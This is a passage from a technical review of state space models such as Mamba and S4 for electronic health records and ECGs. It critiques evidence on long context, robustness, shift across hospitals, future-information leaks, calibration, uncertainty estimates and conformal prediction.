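| 1,024 | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.783 | 0.795 |
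| 2,048 | – | 0.800 | 0.800 | – |
| 4,096 | 0.802 | 0.797 | 0.794 | 0.797 |
| 8,192 | 0.800 | – | – | 0.766 |
| 16,384 | 0.807 | – | – | 0.732 |

With 1,024 tokens, Mamba was slightly behind Llama and Hyena, so its lead comes from reading more of the record and not from a general advantage of the architecture. Most of the improvement had appeared by 4,096 tokens. Hyena got much worse with longer input, so a model that can accept a long record doesn't necessarily benefit from it. Wornow and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the Transformers beyond 4,096 tokens, so it is unknown whether Llama would have matched Mamba at longer lengths.

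Mamba's gain over CLMBR-t-base was statistically significant for six of the 14 tasks. More than 40% of the average gain came from a single task, predicting a new diagnosis of coeliac disease, where Mamba's AUROC was higher by 0.194. The test set for that task has only 21 positive labels from 13 patients. Llama gained more on the same task (0.227) with a context of 512 tokens, so Mamba's gain there is probably not due to long context.

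Low blood sodium is a better example of longer input helping. Mamba's gain over CLMBR-t-base rose from 0.014 with 1,024 tokens to 0.070 with 16,384. The test set has 19,274 positive labels, but they come from only 1,224 patients, or about 16 labels per patient. If the researchers computed confidence intervals by resampling labels rather than patients, the intervals are too narrow.

A longer context can improve predictions only for patients whose records are long enough to fill it. The median patient in the pretraining data had 121 events, so 512 tokens would cover most patients' whole history. Patients with longer records tend to be the sickest, and hospitals have the most reason to make predictions about them.

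The advantage of a longer context also depended on how the researchers used the model. In one experiment, instead of using the fitted classifier, they had the model generate 20 possible continuations of each patient's record and took the share containing the event as its predicted probability. When the context grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, Mamba's AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.643 for readmission within 30 days and from 0.660 to 0.563 for new hypertension. For heart attacks, both versions performed close to chance. With 20 continuations, the probability can change only in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for rare events.

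### Repetition, irregular gaps and disease progression

Wornow and colleagues also examined three properties that make health records different from ordinary text.

In copy-forwarding, staff record the same diagnosis again at later visits, often for billing. The researchers measured repetition as the share of a patient's distinct codes that occur more than once. If a record contains diabetes three times, hypertension twice, and influenza and a fracture once each, two of the four codes recur, so the repetition rate is 50%.

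Consecutive entries are also irregularly spaced and can be a minute or several years apart. The standard deviation of these gaps measures the irregularity.

Finally, later entries in a record are harder to predict than earlier ones. Wornow and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is 10 if the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely entries. In text, perplexity usually falls as the model reads more, but in the health records it rose. They attribute the rise to disease progression, since patients develop more varied and complicated illnesses as they age. But the rise began within the first hundred tokens, which seems early for an effect of ageing. The mix of patients also changes with position, because only patients with very long records have a five-thousandth entry, and their care may be less predictable from the start. Measuring perplexity on the same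 patients at every position would separate the two explanations.

The researchers ranked the test patients within each task by repetition and by irregularity, and divided each ranking into quartiles. They computed each quartile's Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), and averaged it over the 14 tasks. They did not use AUROC because it can't be calculated when every patient has the same outcome, as happened in some quartiles. These are the results for irregularity (lower scores are better).

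| Model | Context length | Least irregular quarter | Second | Third | Most irregular quarter | Rise from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,024 | 0.0693 | 0.0729 | 0.0731 | 0.0764 | 0.0071 |
| Mamba | 16,384 | 0.0641 | 0.0678 | 0.0679 | 0.0723 | 0.0082 |
| Llama | 512 | 0.0694 | 0.0730 | 0.0713 | 0.0749 | 0.0055 |
| Llama | 4,096 | 0.0664 | 0.0705 | 0.0694 | 0.0740 | 0.0076 |
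| CLMBR-t-base | 512 | 0.0683 | 0.0741 | 0.0721 | 0.0777 | 0.0094 |

Wornow and colleagues conclude that models with longer contexts are more robust to these properties. This is true for Mamba in that the longer version had a lower error in every quarter of patients. By a stricter definition, a more robust model's error should rise less as conditions get harder, but the longer version's error rose more, by 13% from the least irregular quarter to the most irregular, compared with 10% for the shorter version. Its advantage was smallest for the most irregular patients, where robustness matters most, at 0.0041 compared with 0.0052 for the least irregular. In all four architectures, the rise was larger for the longest context than for the shortest. For repetition, the rise was similar in both versions of Mamba, at 0.0146 for the shorter and 0.0141 for the longer.

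The rise in Brier score may not reflect irregularity, because the score also depends on how common the outcome is. If 7% of a group will have the outcome, predicting 7% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065. If the rate is 8%, predicting 8% for everyone gives 0.074. This difference of one percentage point in the outcome rate would produce a rise as large as the one in the table. Publishing the outcome rate for each quarter, or comparing each model's score with that of a constant prediction, would show how much of the rise remains after accounting for the outcome rate.

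The measure of irregularity, the standard deviation of the gaps between entries, also depends on how many entries each visit produces. Suppose two patients each visit the hospital five times, exactly a year apart. If each visit produces 10 entries on the same day for the first patient and 100 for the second, the standard deviations are 100 and 33 days. The first patient counts as three times as irregular, although the two patients' visits were equally regular. The most irregular quarter may therefore contain many patients with sparse records, who have less to gain from a longer context.

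In the main experiments, Mamba also received no explicit information about time. It read the codes in order and could not distinguish a gap of ten years from one of ten minutes unless the codes themselves indicated the difference. Wornow and colleagues tried inserting tokens for the length of each gap between visits, but this slightly lowered performance, possibly because the extra tokens displace medical entries and add steps over which the model can lose earlier information.

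### A different hospital or a later year

Wornow and colleagues warn that their results may not generalise, because the pretraining data came from one institution. Fallahpour and colleagues also trained and tested EHRMamba on data from a single hospital. We therefore have to rely partly on how these models process a record to infer how they would behave elsewhere.

A model can process only the codes in its vocabulary. The pretraining data in *Context Clues* contained more than 3 million distinct codes, but the vocabulary has only 39,811 tokens for medical entries, selected by how informative they were in that data. The software drops the remaining entries before they reach the model. A second hospital may use a local code for something the first hospital recorded with a standard one, and the software would then drop that entry without an error message. Measuring the share of entries dropped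 at each hospital is an easy first check.

Errors in handling laboratory values can be harder to notice. The software replaces each number with one of ten tokens, according to the range it falls into in the training data. A normal glucose result is about 99 mg/dL, or 5.5 mmol/L. If the training hospital used mg/dL and the new hospital uses mmol/L, the software would put every glucose result in the lowest range, and the model would process an ordinary record as a series of dangerously low results.

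Changes over time raise similar problems. US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 diagnosis codes in October 2015, so the codes for many diseases changed overnight. Mapping both versions to a common vocabulary helps, but it can't supply a token for a drug or disease that did not exist when the model was trained. EHRMamba may have another weakness because it gives each event a time value, counted in weeks from a reference point. If that point is a fixed calendar date, every record from a year after the training data ends contains values outside the range the model learned from.

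Randomly splitting patients into training and test sets hides all of this, because both sets cover the same years. The auditor should train on earlier years and test on later ones. A lower score on the later years doesn't prove the model is outdated, because those patients may be harder to predict. Suppose a model trained on records up to 2018 has an AUROC of 0.84 on patients from 2019 and 0.77 on patients from 2024. A second model, trained on the same number of records from 2019 to 2023, scores 0.78 on the 2024 patients. Retraining would then recover only 0.01 of the drop, and most of the rest would be due to the 2024 patients being harder to predict. To audit a model at a new hospital, the auditor can make the same comparison with a model trained there.

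### Does an old diagnosis still count?

Recency bias is a tendency to give recent entries too much influence. It is a risk for an SSM because an input's influence fades a little with every later entry. To keep half of a diagnosis's influence over 16,000 entries, a layer would need to retain 99.996% of it at every step. Context length is therefore an upper limit on how much of the record the model can use, and its actual memory may be much shorter.

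How the model forms its prediction also matters. EHRMamba and the models in *Context Clues* predict from the last token, so information about an early diagnosis has to be retained until then. Mehari and Strodthoff's S4 model for ECGs averages its final layer's outputs over the whole input, so information from early samples can reach the prediction without being retained through every later update.

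Copying diagnoses forward can hide the bias. If a channel keeps 99% of its state at each entry, a kidney disease diagnosis recorded once, 500 entries ago, retains 0.7% of its original signal. If staff recorded it again every 100 entries, with the latest copy 100 entries ago, the remaining signals add up to 57% of one entry's original signal. Training at a hospital that copies diagnoses forward may therefore not require a model to retain information for long. At a hospital that records each chronic disease once, the same model could miss old diagnoses even though they are in the record and the patients are just as ill. A change in how often records repeat diagnoses is thus a form of distribution shift, and a good score on repetitive records could make the model's memory look better than it is.

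In EHRMamba, Fallahpour and colleagues replace the first and last tokens of a record with a marker for the task, such as predicting death within a month. This might help, because the marker at the beginning could let the model retain different entries for different tasks. The marker can't have this effect in the first layer, where the step size depends only on the current entry and its close neighbours. From the second layer on, each entry's representation may carry information about the task, as long as the model's state still retains information from the marker.

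Whether an early diagnosis still affects the output is something an auditor can measure directly:

1. Choose patients whose record contains the diagnosis once, near the beginning, with no later copies or treatments that imply it.
2. Replace the diagnosis with a routine entry in the same position and measure the change in the logit.
3. Put the diagnosis at several later positions instead, with the dates and ages adjusted, and plot its effect against the number of entries that follow it.
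4. Return it to its original place and add routine entries between it and the end of the record, within the period the record already covers.

The fourth step checks whether an old event's effect shrinks because the model is forgetting it or because the event matters less clinically. A fracture from 20 years ago may deserve little weight, so an effect that shrinks with time isn't necessarily a fault. But a penicillin allergy is just as important after 300 routine blood pressure readings as before them. If its effect falls when the auditor adds such readings, the model is forgetting. Since the readings can also change the prediction on their own, the auditor should add them to records without the allergy too, and subtract the change they cause there.

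A simpler experiment would show how much the long context contributes overall. The auditor gives the 16,384-token Mamba only the last 1,024 tokens of each record and compares its score with its score on the full record. *Context Clues* doesn't isolate this contribution because it trained a separate model for each context length. The longer-context model may have learned better representations of recent events from seeing longer records in training.

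### ECGs from other machines

Users can adapt S4 to equipment with a different sampling rate by adjusting the step size Δ after training. Suppose a layer has A = −1 and uses Δ = 0.1 for an ECG with 100 samples per second. At 500 samples per second, five samples cover the time that one did before, so the user sets Δ to 0.02. Five steps then retain e^(−0.02 × 5) = e^(−0.1) of the state, the same fraction that one step retained before.

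Mehari and Strodthoff trained S4 on the PTB-XL ECG collection at 100, 200 and 500 samples per second and tested each model at all three rates. Across the nine combinations, the AUROC averaged over 71 labels stayed between 0.9414 and 0.9421. Mamba would need more care when the sampling rate changes. A user could rescale the step sizes it computes, but its short convolution spans a fixed number of samples, so it would cover only a fifth as much time at 500 samples per second as at 100.

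This result is convincing for sampling rates, but all the recordings came from PTB-XL, so the experiment didn't test the different filters, electrodes and noise that a new device can have, or the different patients at a new hospital. S4's advantage in accuracy also varied between collections. On PTB-XL it scored 0.942, significantly better than a convolutional network (0.929) and a recurrent one (0.930). On the Chapman collection all three scored above 0.98, with no significant differences. In each case the researchers trained and tested the models on the same collection.

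Later work by the same researchers did not add an outside test. In *Towards quantitative precision for ECG analysis*, Mehari and Strodthoff (2023) pretrained S4 without labels by having it recognise what comes 120 milliseconds later in a recording, and they also gave it the patient's age, sex, height and weight. Both additions improved performance, but the larger pretraining collection includes PTB-XL and Chapman, which they also used for testing. The patient data could also cause errors at other hospitals. The model receives a separate signal when height or weight is missing, and staff may leave out these measurements for patients too ill to stand on a scale. The signal would mean something else at a hospital that records these measurements differently.

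Newer SSMs have not clearly improved on S4 for ECGs. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) compares four architectures trained from scratch on three datasets. S4 came first or level with the best on all three, ahead of Mamba-2, while Mamba-1 led on one. The study tested only one configuration of each Mamba model, so tuning might narrow the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that evidence about S4 applies to Mamba, or that a hospital should replace one with the other.

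The number of leads can matter far more than the sampling rate. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) tests eight pretrained models on lead I alone, the kind of signal a small device can record. ECG-CPC, which its name suggests is the closest relative of the pretrained S4 model, averaged an AUROC of 50.9% on PTB-XL, no better than guessing. Four of the other models scored between 51% and 54%, so the failure is not specific to one architecture. The study's own model, RELAY, reached 76.3%. On another dataset, CODE 15%, ECG-CPC scored 58.7% and RELAY 95.5%. A single lead can evidently carry useful information that the weaker models failed to use under these conditions.

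Training on one lead from the start may avoid much of the loss. In the bachelor's thesis *ECG for laboratory values*, Palanchuk (2026) combined S4 with a network for patient data to predict NT-proBNP, a blood substance that rises when the heart is under strain. The AUROC for distinguishing high from low values was 0.876 with twelve leads and 0.849 with lead II alone. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 50.9%, because the task and lead differ. They also don't isolate the ECG's contribution, since the model received patient data and NT-proBNP levels are related to age.

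Palanchuk's estimates of the exact value were much less useful. With twelve leads, the average error was 514 picograms per millilitre, which is larger than the threshold of 300 that doctors commonly use to rule out acute heart failure. The earlier *Abnormality Prediction and Forecasting of Laboratory Values from Electrocardiogram Signals* (2024) reports AUROCs above 0.70 for up to 26 laboratory values. Both studies trained their models on patients who had a blood test, usually because a doctor had a reason to order one. People who wear a smartwatch are much healthier. Palanchuk used only MIMIC-IV and concludes that blood tests remain necessary and that the method needs testing on independent data.

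*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) gives an example of such a test for a Transformer. The study used ECGs from 17,529 patients at ten sites in three US health systems to detect a weak heart, and the researchers kept three sites, with 4,092 patients, out of development. The condition was equally common at those sites (8.72%) and in the internal validation set (8.71%), so prevalence would not explain a difference in performance. However, each of the three sites belonged to a health system that also supplied training data. Sites in one system may share equipment and procedures, so a site from a fourth system would be a harder test.

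Comparable tests of SSMs across sites seem to be scarce for EEG, sleep and wearable recordings. The ECG results suggest that such tests should vary the sampling rate, the number and position of the sensors, the device, and the patients, first one at a time and then together. To test the effect of sensor position, the auditor needs simultaneous recordings from both positions, because otherwise the patients or their condition would change too.

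### Information from the future

Some models fail in use because they were tested with information that a clinician would not have had at the time. A model that monitors a patient must compute its output at hour 6 using only entries up to hour 6. During testing, the complete record is usually available, so a programming error can let later entries affect earlier outputs.

In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a simple test for whether later tokens affect a model's outputs at earlier positions. They run the model on a sequence, change only the last token, run it again and compare every layer's outputs at all earlier positions. In a correct left-to-right model, the difference is exactly zero. Otherwise, the first layer with a difference shows where to look for the error. They deliberately introduced 192 such errors across eight language models, including a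 Mamba model, and the test identified the right layer each time.

Programmers often check for leaks by inspecting the attention mask, the part of a Transformer that blocks access to later tokens. This check detected none of the 192 errors, and a pure Mamba model has no mask to inspect. Comparing only the final outputs detected leaks as well as the full test did, but was worse at locating them. A hospital without access to a vendor's code could therefore run this simpler test, provided the software returns an output for each point in time.

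Kim and colleagues found that information leaked from later tokens into earlier outputs in two published language models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which combine attention with Mamba-2 layers. To save time, the code for these layers divides a sequence into chunks and passes each one a summary of the earlier chunks. In both models, a sum ran over the wrong index, so the summary could include information from the chunk itself and from later chunks. The first chunk was unaffected because it always starts from an empty state. In Zamba2, changing token 400 altered the outputs from position 256, where the second chunk begins. In Nemotron-H, the leak began at position 128. Correcting the faulty lines reduced the change in outputs before the altered token to exactly zero in both models.

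The two models contain identical copies of the faulty lines, so this is a single error and is weak evidence of how common such leaks are. The error occurs in the version of the code that runs when certain fast GPU routines are not installed. Kim and colleagues could not test the fast version. A research team might therefore evaluate a model with the leak on one computer, while the hospital runs it without the leak on another.

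No clinical data were involved, but such an error could inflate a retrospective clinical result. The hypothetical sepsis model that detects antibiotic orders had an AUROC of 0.875 once the orders were in the record and 0.5 six hours earlier. Suppose researchers run the complete record through a leaking model and evaluate its output at the earlier time. The later order could influence that output, and the model could appear to predict sepsis six hours ahead with an AUROC of up to 0.875. At the bedside, the order would not exist yet, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Training makes this worse because a model with access to the next entries will learn to rely on them. Its training error falls, and researchers who choose among models by that error would tend to choose the one with the leak.

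The leak would do less harm in a study like *Context Clues*, which cuts each record off at the time of prediction, so no later entries can leak into the test. It could still harm pretraining, because the model then reads long stretches of the record and has to predict each next entry.

A clinical version of the test would change all the events after a chosen time in a real record and check that the outputs up to that time stay the same. It would also need to account for the mistakes Kim and colleagues made.

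- **A long enough record.** They first tested sequences of 48 tokens, which fit into one chunk and could not have revealed the error. The median record in *Context Clues*, with 121 events, would also have fitted into a single chunk of either faulty model.
- **A deliberate leak.** Three Falcon-H1 models seemed to pass, but only because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output whatever the input. Introducing an error on purpose, and confirming that the test detects it, rules this out.
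- **Changes of different sizes.** Two other models showed tiny differences of about 0.00001. These did not grow when the researchers made the change to the input larger, so they were rounding errors. In Zamba2, the difference grew about 300-fold.

Some models are designed to process a recording in both directions, including one version of the S4 model for ECGs. This is harmless when a doctor interprets a finished recording. A seizure alarm can't use signal that hasn't been recorded yet, so an auditor would have to test the model at each moment of prediction using only the recording up to that moment.

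The test should start with the raw data, not the model's prepared input. If the software divides an ECG by the largest value in the whole recording, a spike in the last second changes every earlier sample before the model reads it. Even a test that starts with raw data can't detect wrong dates in a record. A hospital may assign a diagnosis code at discharge but date it to the day of admission, and the model would then receive the answer as part of the patient's history. The time of prediction also needs checking. For 30-day readmission, a table in *Context Clues* puts the prediction at the end of the day of discharge, but the written definition puts it at the end of the day of admission. Using the later time could give the model a whole hospital stay's worth of extra information.

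## When is a single prediction reliable enough to act on?

A good AUROC shows that a model ranks patients well, but a clinician with one patient needs to know how likely that patient is to be ill and whether that probability is high enough to justify treatment. The probability depends on how common the disease is, and the threshold for treatment depends on how much harm the treatment can do, but the AUROC reflects neither.

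### What an alert is worth

Suppose a model raises an alert for 80% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of those who don't (its specificity). If its only output is alert or no alert, its AUROC is 0.85. If 2% of patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, 20 have it and 980 don't. The model raises alerts for 16 of the patients with the disease and 98 of those without it, so 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct. This share is the positive predictive value. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 67% of the same model's alerts would be correct, but its AUROC would still be 0.85.

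Whether 14% is enough depends on what the alert leads to. It may justify a second blood test but not an operation. Net benefit combines the two considerations in one number:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alerts among n patients, and t is the action threshold, the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. With t = 10%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the harm of nine unnecessary treatments cancels out the benefit of one necessary treatment.

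| Policy | Ill patients treated, per 1,000 | Healthy patients treated, per 1,000 | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with an alert | 16 | 98 | 0.005 |
| Treat everyone | 20 | 980 | −0.089 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 0.005 is equivalent to finding five ill patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. The threshold reflects a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary treatment, so it has to come from clinicians and patients, not from the model's training data. In this example, following the alerts is better than treating no one only if the threshold is below 14%, the positive predictive value, and better than treating everyone only if it is above 0.45%, the risk among patients without an alert (4 of 886).

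The result should be checked at more than one value of the threshold t, because its sign can change with t. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), a study of disease prediction with language models, reports net benefit at thresholds below, near and above the share of patients who have the disease. It treats a positive decision as a referral for review.

### Calibration

An alert looks the same for every flagged patient. A predicted probability is more useful, provided it is accurate, because the clinician can compare it with the threshold for a particular treatment. A model is calibrated if about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the disease, and the same holds for every other predicted risk. The AUROC can't detect poor calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged.

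To draw a calibration curve, an auditor groups patients by predicted risk and plots each group's average prediction against the share who had the outcome. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the groups' predicted and observed risks, weighted by group size.

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, mixes calibration with the ability to tell patients apart. If a share w of patients receive the prediction p, and a fraction o of them have the outcome, then

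Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² + Σ w · o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second gets smaller as the model separates patients into groups with very high or very low risk. The alert model is an example of how the two sums interact.

| Predicted risk | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| 14% with an alert, 0.45% without | 0.85 | 0 | 0.0177 |
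| 50% with an alert, 0.45% without | 0.85 | 0.041 | 0.0325 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated but useless. The third ranks patients as well as the second, yet its Brier score is worse than the first model's. All three Brier scores look excellent only because the disease is rare. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) therefore adds the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to that of a constant prediction. The three models would have skill scores of 0, 0.10 and −0.66.

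*Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025) compares Mamba and Mamba-2 with several Transformers and uses the Brier score to measure calibration. But one model could have a better Brier score than another only because it better separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't. The same is true of the Brier scores that Wornow and colleagues report for patients with irregular records.

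Recalibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the network. Suppose a clinic where 2% of patients have a disease adopts a model trained at a hospital where 10% had it. If ill patients look the same in both places, and healthy patients do too, the predicted odds are 5.4 times too high for every patient. A predicted risk of 40% should be 11%. Platt recalibration fits two numbers, a and b, on a separate set of patients and replaces the logit with a × logit + b. In this example, a would be 1 and b about −1.69.

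A more flexible method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. Patients on the same step get the same risk, so their ranking relative to each other is lost. In *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models*, the two methods gave similar calibration, but isotonic regression lowered the AUROC for dementia. In *Cite What You Explore*, the raw probabilities of the first-stage models had worse Brier scores than a constant prediction on both datasets, and recalibration on validation patients improved all three models. These methods don't depend on the model's architecture, so a hospital can recalibrate an SSM in the same way.

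### How well calibrated are Mamba models?

In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) pretrained six health-record models, including a 120-million-parameter Mamba model. They pretrained each model once on records of about 6.7 million patients from Columbia University's medical centre and once on MIMIC-IV. They then left the networks unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to their outputs for each prediction task, 14 at Columbia and six on MIMIC-IV. They compared these with the best of four conventional models trained on summaries such as event counts. The table gives the average ECE.

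| Data | Mamba | Llama | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia, many labelled examples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Columbia, few labelled examples | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| MIMIC-IV, many labelled examples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| MIMIC-IV, few labelled examples | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Mamba's probabilities were on average within about one percentage point of the observed rates with up to 100,000 labelled examples per task. With few examples, its average error at Columbia was eight points, twice that of the conventional model. An error that large could give a patient with a 2% risk a prediction of 10%, the threshold in the earlier example. Pretrained models are most attractive when labels are scarce, because they then rank patients better than conventional models do, but their probabilities are also least trustworthy in that situation.

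Calibration error varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. At Columbia, with many labels, Mamba's ECE was 0.002 for death in hospital and 0.074 for progression from psychosis to schizophrenia. That one task accounts for about 60% of the total error over all 14, and the conventional model did much better on it (0.041). Mamba's ECE for coeliac disease was 0.000, although its AUROC was only 0.637. The Brier score of 0.001 implies that roughly one patient in a thousand had the diagnosis, so a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.1% would also have an ECE of zero. For rare diseases, an auditor should compare predicted and observed rates as a ratio, because a tenfold error can look negligible in percentage points.

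The other direct measurement showed much worse calibration. In *ReTAMamba*, Kim and Park (2026) used their model of the same name to predict death in hospital from 17 clinical variables recorded during the first 48 hours of intensive care. The model gives less weight to a missing measurement the longer it has been since the variable was last measured. They measured calibration on eICU, a database from many US hospitals, and averaged the results over five training runs.

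| Model | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.764 | 0.233 | 0.351 |
| Transformer | 0.784 | 0.183 | 0.257 |
| Mamba | 0.774 | 0.181 | 0.262 |
| ReTAMamba | 0.793 | 0.162 | 0.221 |

Kim and Park conclude that ReTAMamba gives more reliable probabilities than the alternatives. It has the lowest error, but an ECE of 0.221 still means its predicted risks are off by 22 percentage points on average. Predicting the overall death rate for every patient would match Mamba's Brier score if 24% of patients died, and ReTAMamba's if 20% did. Kim and Park call the outcome highly imbalanced, so the death rate was probably below 20%. If so, that constant prediction would have had a better Brier score than any of these models.

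One possible cause is that the training gave extra weight to deaths. This is common when an outcome is rare, and it raises all predicted risks. If so, recalibrating on the validation patients would correct most of the error and might change the ranking of the models. The difference between Mamba and the Transformer is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the results do not show that either architecture is better calibrated.

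For ECGs, the evidence is thinner. Mehari and Strodthoff established S4's advantage with the AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, and 100 of them have the disease. The model is calibrated across all 1,000 patients, but not within the two groups they belong to. In group A, 60 of 800 patients have the disease, so the true risk is 7.5%, while in group B, 40 of 200 do, so it is 20%. If the action threshold is 15%, clinicians who rely on the model will treat no one in group B, even though the group's true risk is above the threshold.

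Recalibration on the whole population can't repair this, because patients in either group who received the same prediction will also receive the same corrected one. The auditor needs a separate calibration curve for each group, and enough outcomes to estimate it. With 200 patients and a true risk of 10%, chance alone could put the observed rate anywhere from about 6% to 14%. For an SSM, grouping patients by length of record as well as by age, sex and ethnicity makes sense, because the state may have lost more of a long history.

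Jeanselme and colleagues' detailed subgroup tables report differences in AUROC between groups. For type 2 diabetes at Columbia, Mamba's AUROC differed by 0.128 between racial groups, compared with 0.140 for the best conventional model and 0.043 for MOTOR, a Transformer trained to predict when events will happen. These differences do not show whether the predicted risks were accurate within each group, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups and still predict twice the actual risk for patients in one of them. Race was missing for 62% of the Columbia patients.

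A model trained for calibration can still be miscalibrated for some groups. *HealthMamba* (2026), which forecasts visits to healthcare facilities rather than patient outcomes, adds a training penalty that pushes the scaled forecast errors across a whole batch towards an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If the variance is 0.25 for half the facilities and 1.75 for the other half, the average variance is still 1, although the model is too cautious about the first half and overconfident about the second.

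### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Two patients can have the same predicted risk based on very different evidence. An ensemble, a set of copies of a model trained from different random starts, can show this difference. If five copies give one patient risks of 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%, and another patient 2%, 4%, 8%, 14% and 22%, the average is 10% for both, but the second patient's prediction depends heavily on the random start.

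Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less computation. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero during training to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version leaves dropout on when the model is in use, runs the same patient's data through the model many times and measures the spread of the predictions. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and found that using 50 or 500 made no significant difference.

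How well this works varies from study to study, and the measurements come from other architectures:

- *DRU-Mixer* (2026), a recurrent model that detects epileptic discharges in EEGs, was better calibrated with Monte Carlo dropout than without it. A wrong prediction had a higher uncertainty than a right one about 89% of the time.
- *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compares the two methods on noisy heart sounds. For one network, ensembles had the lower ECE (0.314 against 0.328). For the other, a recurrent network, dropout did (0.210 against 0.222). The choice of network mattered far more than the choice of method, and all four values are poor.
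- *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) tested both methods on pulse signals and found that their reliability depended considerably on the model and on the metric.
- *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) cites a finding that dropout's uncertainty maps for brain tumours were poorly calibrated near the tumour's edge, where errors are most likely.

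*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives Monte Carlo dropout's dependence on the dropout rate as a reason it is less well calibrated than ensembles.

For Mamba models on medical data, there is little beyond proposals for estimating the reliability of a single prediction. Saber Latibari and colleagues mention MambaMIR, which combines Mamba with Monte Carlo dropout to reconstruct medical images, but their own tests of Mamba's reliability measure accuracy. Because Mamba is recurrent, dropout can either be redrawn at every step or drawn once and kept for the whole record, a choice that doesn't arise with image networks. Suppose one number in the state keeps 99% of its value at each step and averages a constant input. With a dropout rate of 10%, redrawn at every step, the input varies by about 33% between passes, but the state varies by only 2% because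 it averages over many steps. If the software keeps one draw for the whole record, the state varies by 33% too. Redrawing at every step could therefore make a model look confident just because the slow parts of its state smooth out the noise.

Neither method detects a mistake that all the copies share. If every copy of the pneumonia model has learned to rely on the portable machine's mark, the copies will agree at hospital B and be wrong for half the patients.

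### Letting the model abstain

A model can abstain when its uncertainty is high and leave the decision to the clinician. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Trustworthy Clinical Gait Analysis* (2026) uses video to measure how people walk. Keeping only the half of the data with the lowest uncertainty consistently reduced errors.

Referring uncertain predictions to clinicians gives them extra work and leaves some patients without an answer from the model. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, and an uncertainty cut-off flags 40 of them along with 190 of the 950 correct predictions. Clinicians then review 230 patients, and the error rate among the other 770 is 1.3%, compared with 5% overall. Because errors are rare, only 17% of the referred predictions are wrong, just as only 14% of the disease alerts were true.

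A report on abstention should give the share of patients for whom the model still makes a prediction and the error rate among them, at several cut-offs and for each patient group. A model that abstains mostly on the sickest patients could have a very low error rate among the rest and still be of little help. The uncertainty score also needs testing on the particular model being used. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a study of diabetic eye disease, compared uncertainty scores for choosing which cases to refer. Their ranking under Monte Carlo dropout was reversed under a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights.

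### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and controls how often the set misses the truth. The split version works with any trained model. The following steps use 999 calibration patients, none of them in the training data, and an error rate of 10%.

1. Give each calibration patient a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
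2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest, because (999 + 1) × 0.9 = 900. Call it q.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score would be at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a pneumonia probability of 85% gets the set {pneumonia}. A patient with 60% gets {pneumonia, no pneumonia}, which is a signal to abstain. If q is 0.4, a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 60% to be included, so a patient with 55% gets an empty set. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets empty sets as a sign that the case is too unusual to classify. With the score used here, however, an empty set for a yes-or-no question means only that the probability was near 50%.

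The 900th score works because the new patient is no different in principle from the other 999. If all 1,000 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the lowest 900 is 90%, whatever the model and however bad its probabilities. Ties can only raise the chance. The exact guarantee is

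P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 90%

where, as *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) spells out, the probability covers the random draw of the calibration patients as well as the new one. With one particular calibration set of 999 patients, the long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

#### An average over patients

The 90% guarantee holds on average across patients, so an individual patient's prediction set may have a lower chance of being right. For example, if 2% of patients are ill, a method that always answers {healthy} is right 98% of the time but misses every ill patient. The same problem arises with outcomes that are usually zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction of Parkinson's Disease Medication Needs* (2025) points out that conformal methods designed for such data are lacking, although many clinical tasks involve these outcomes.

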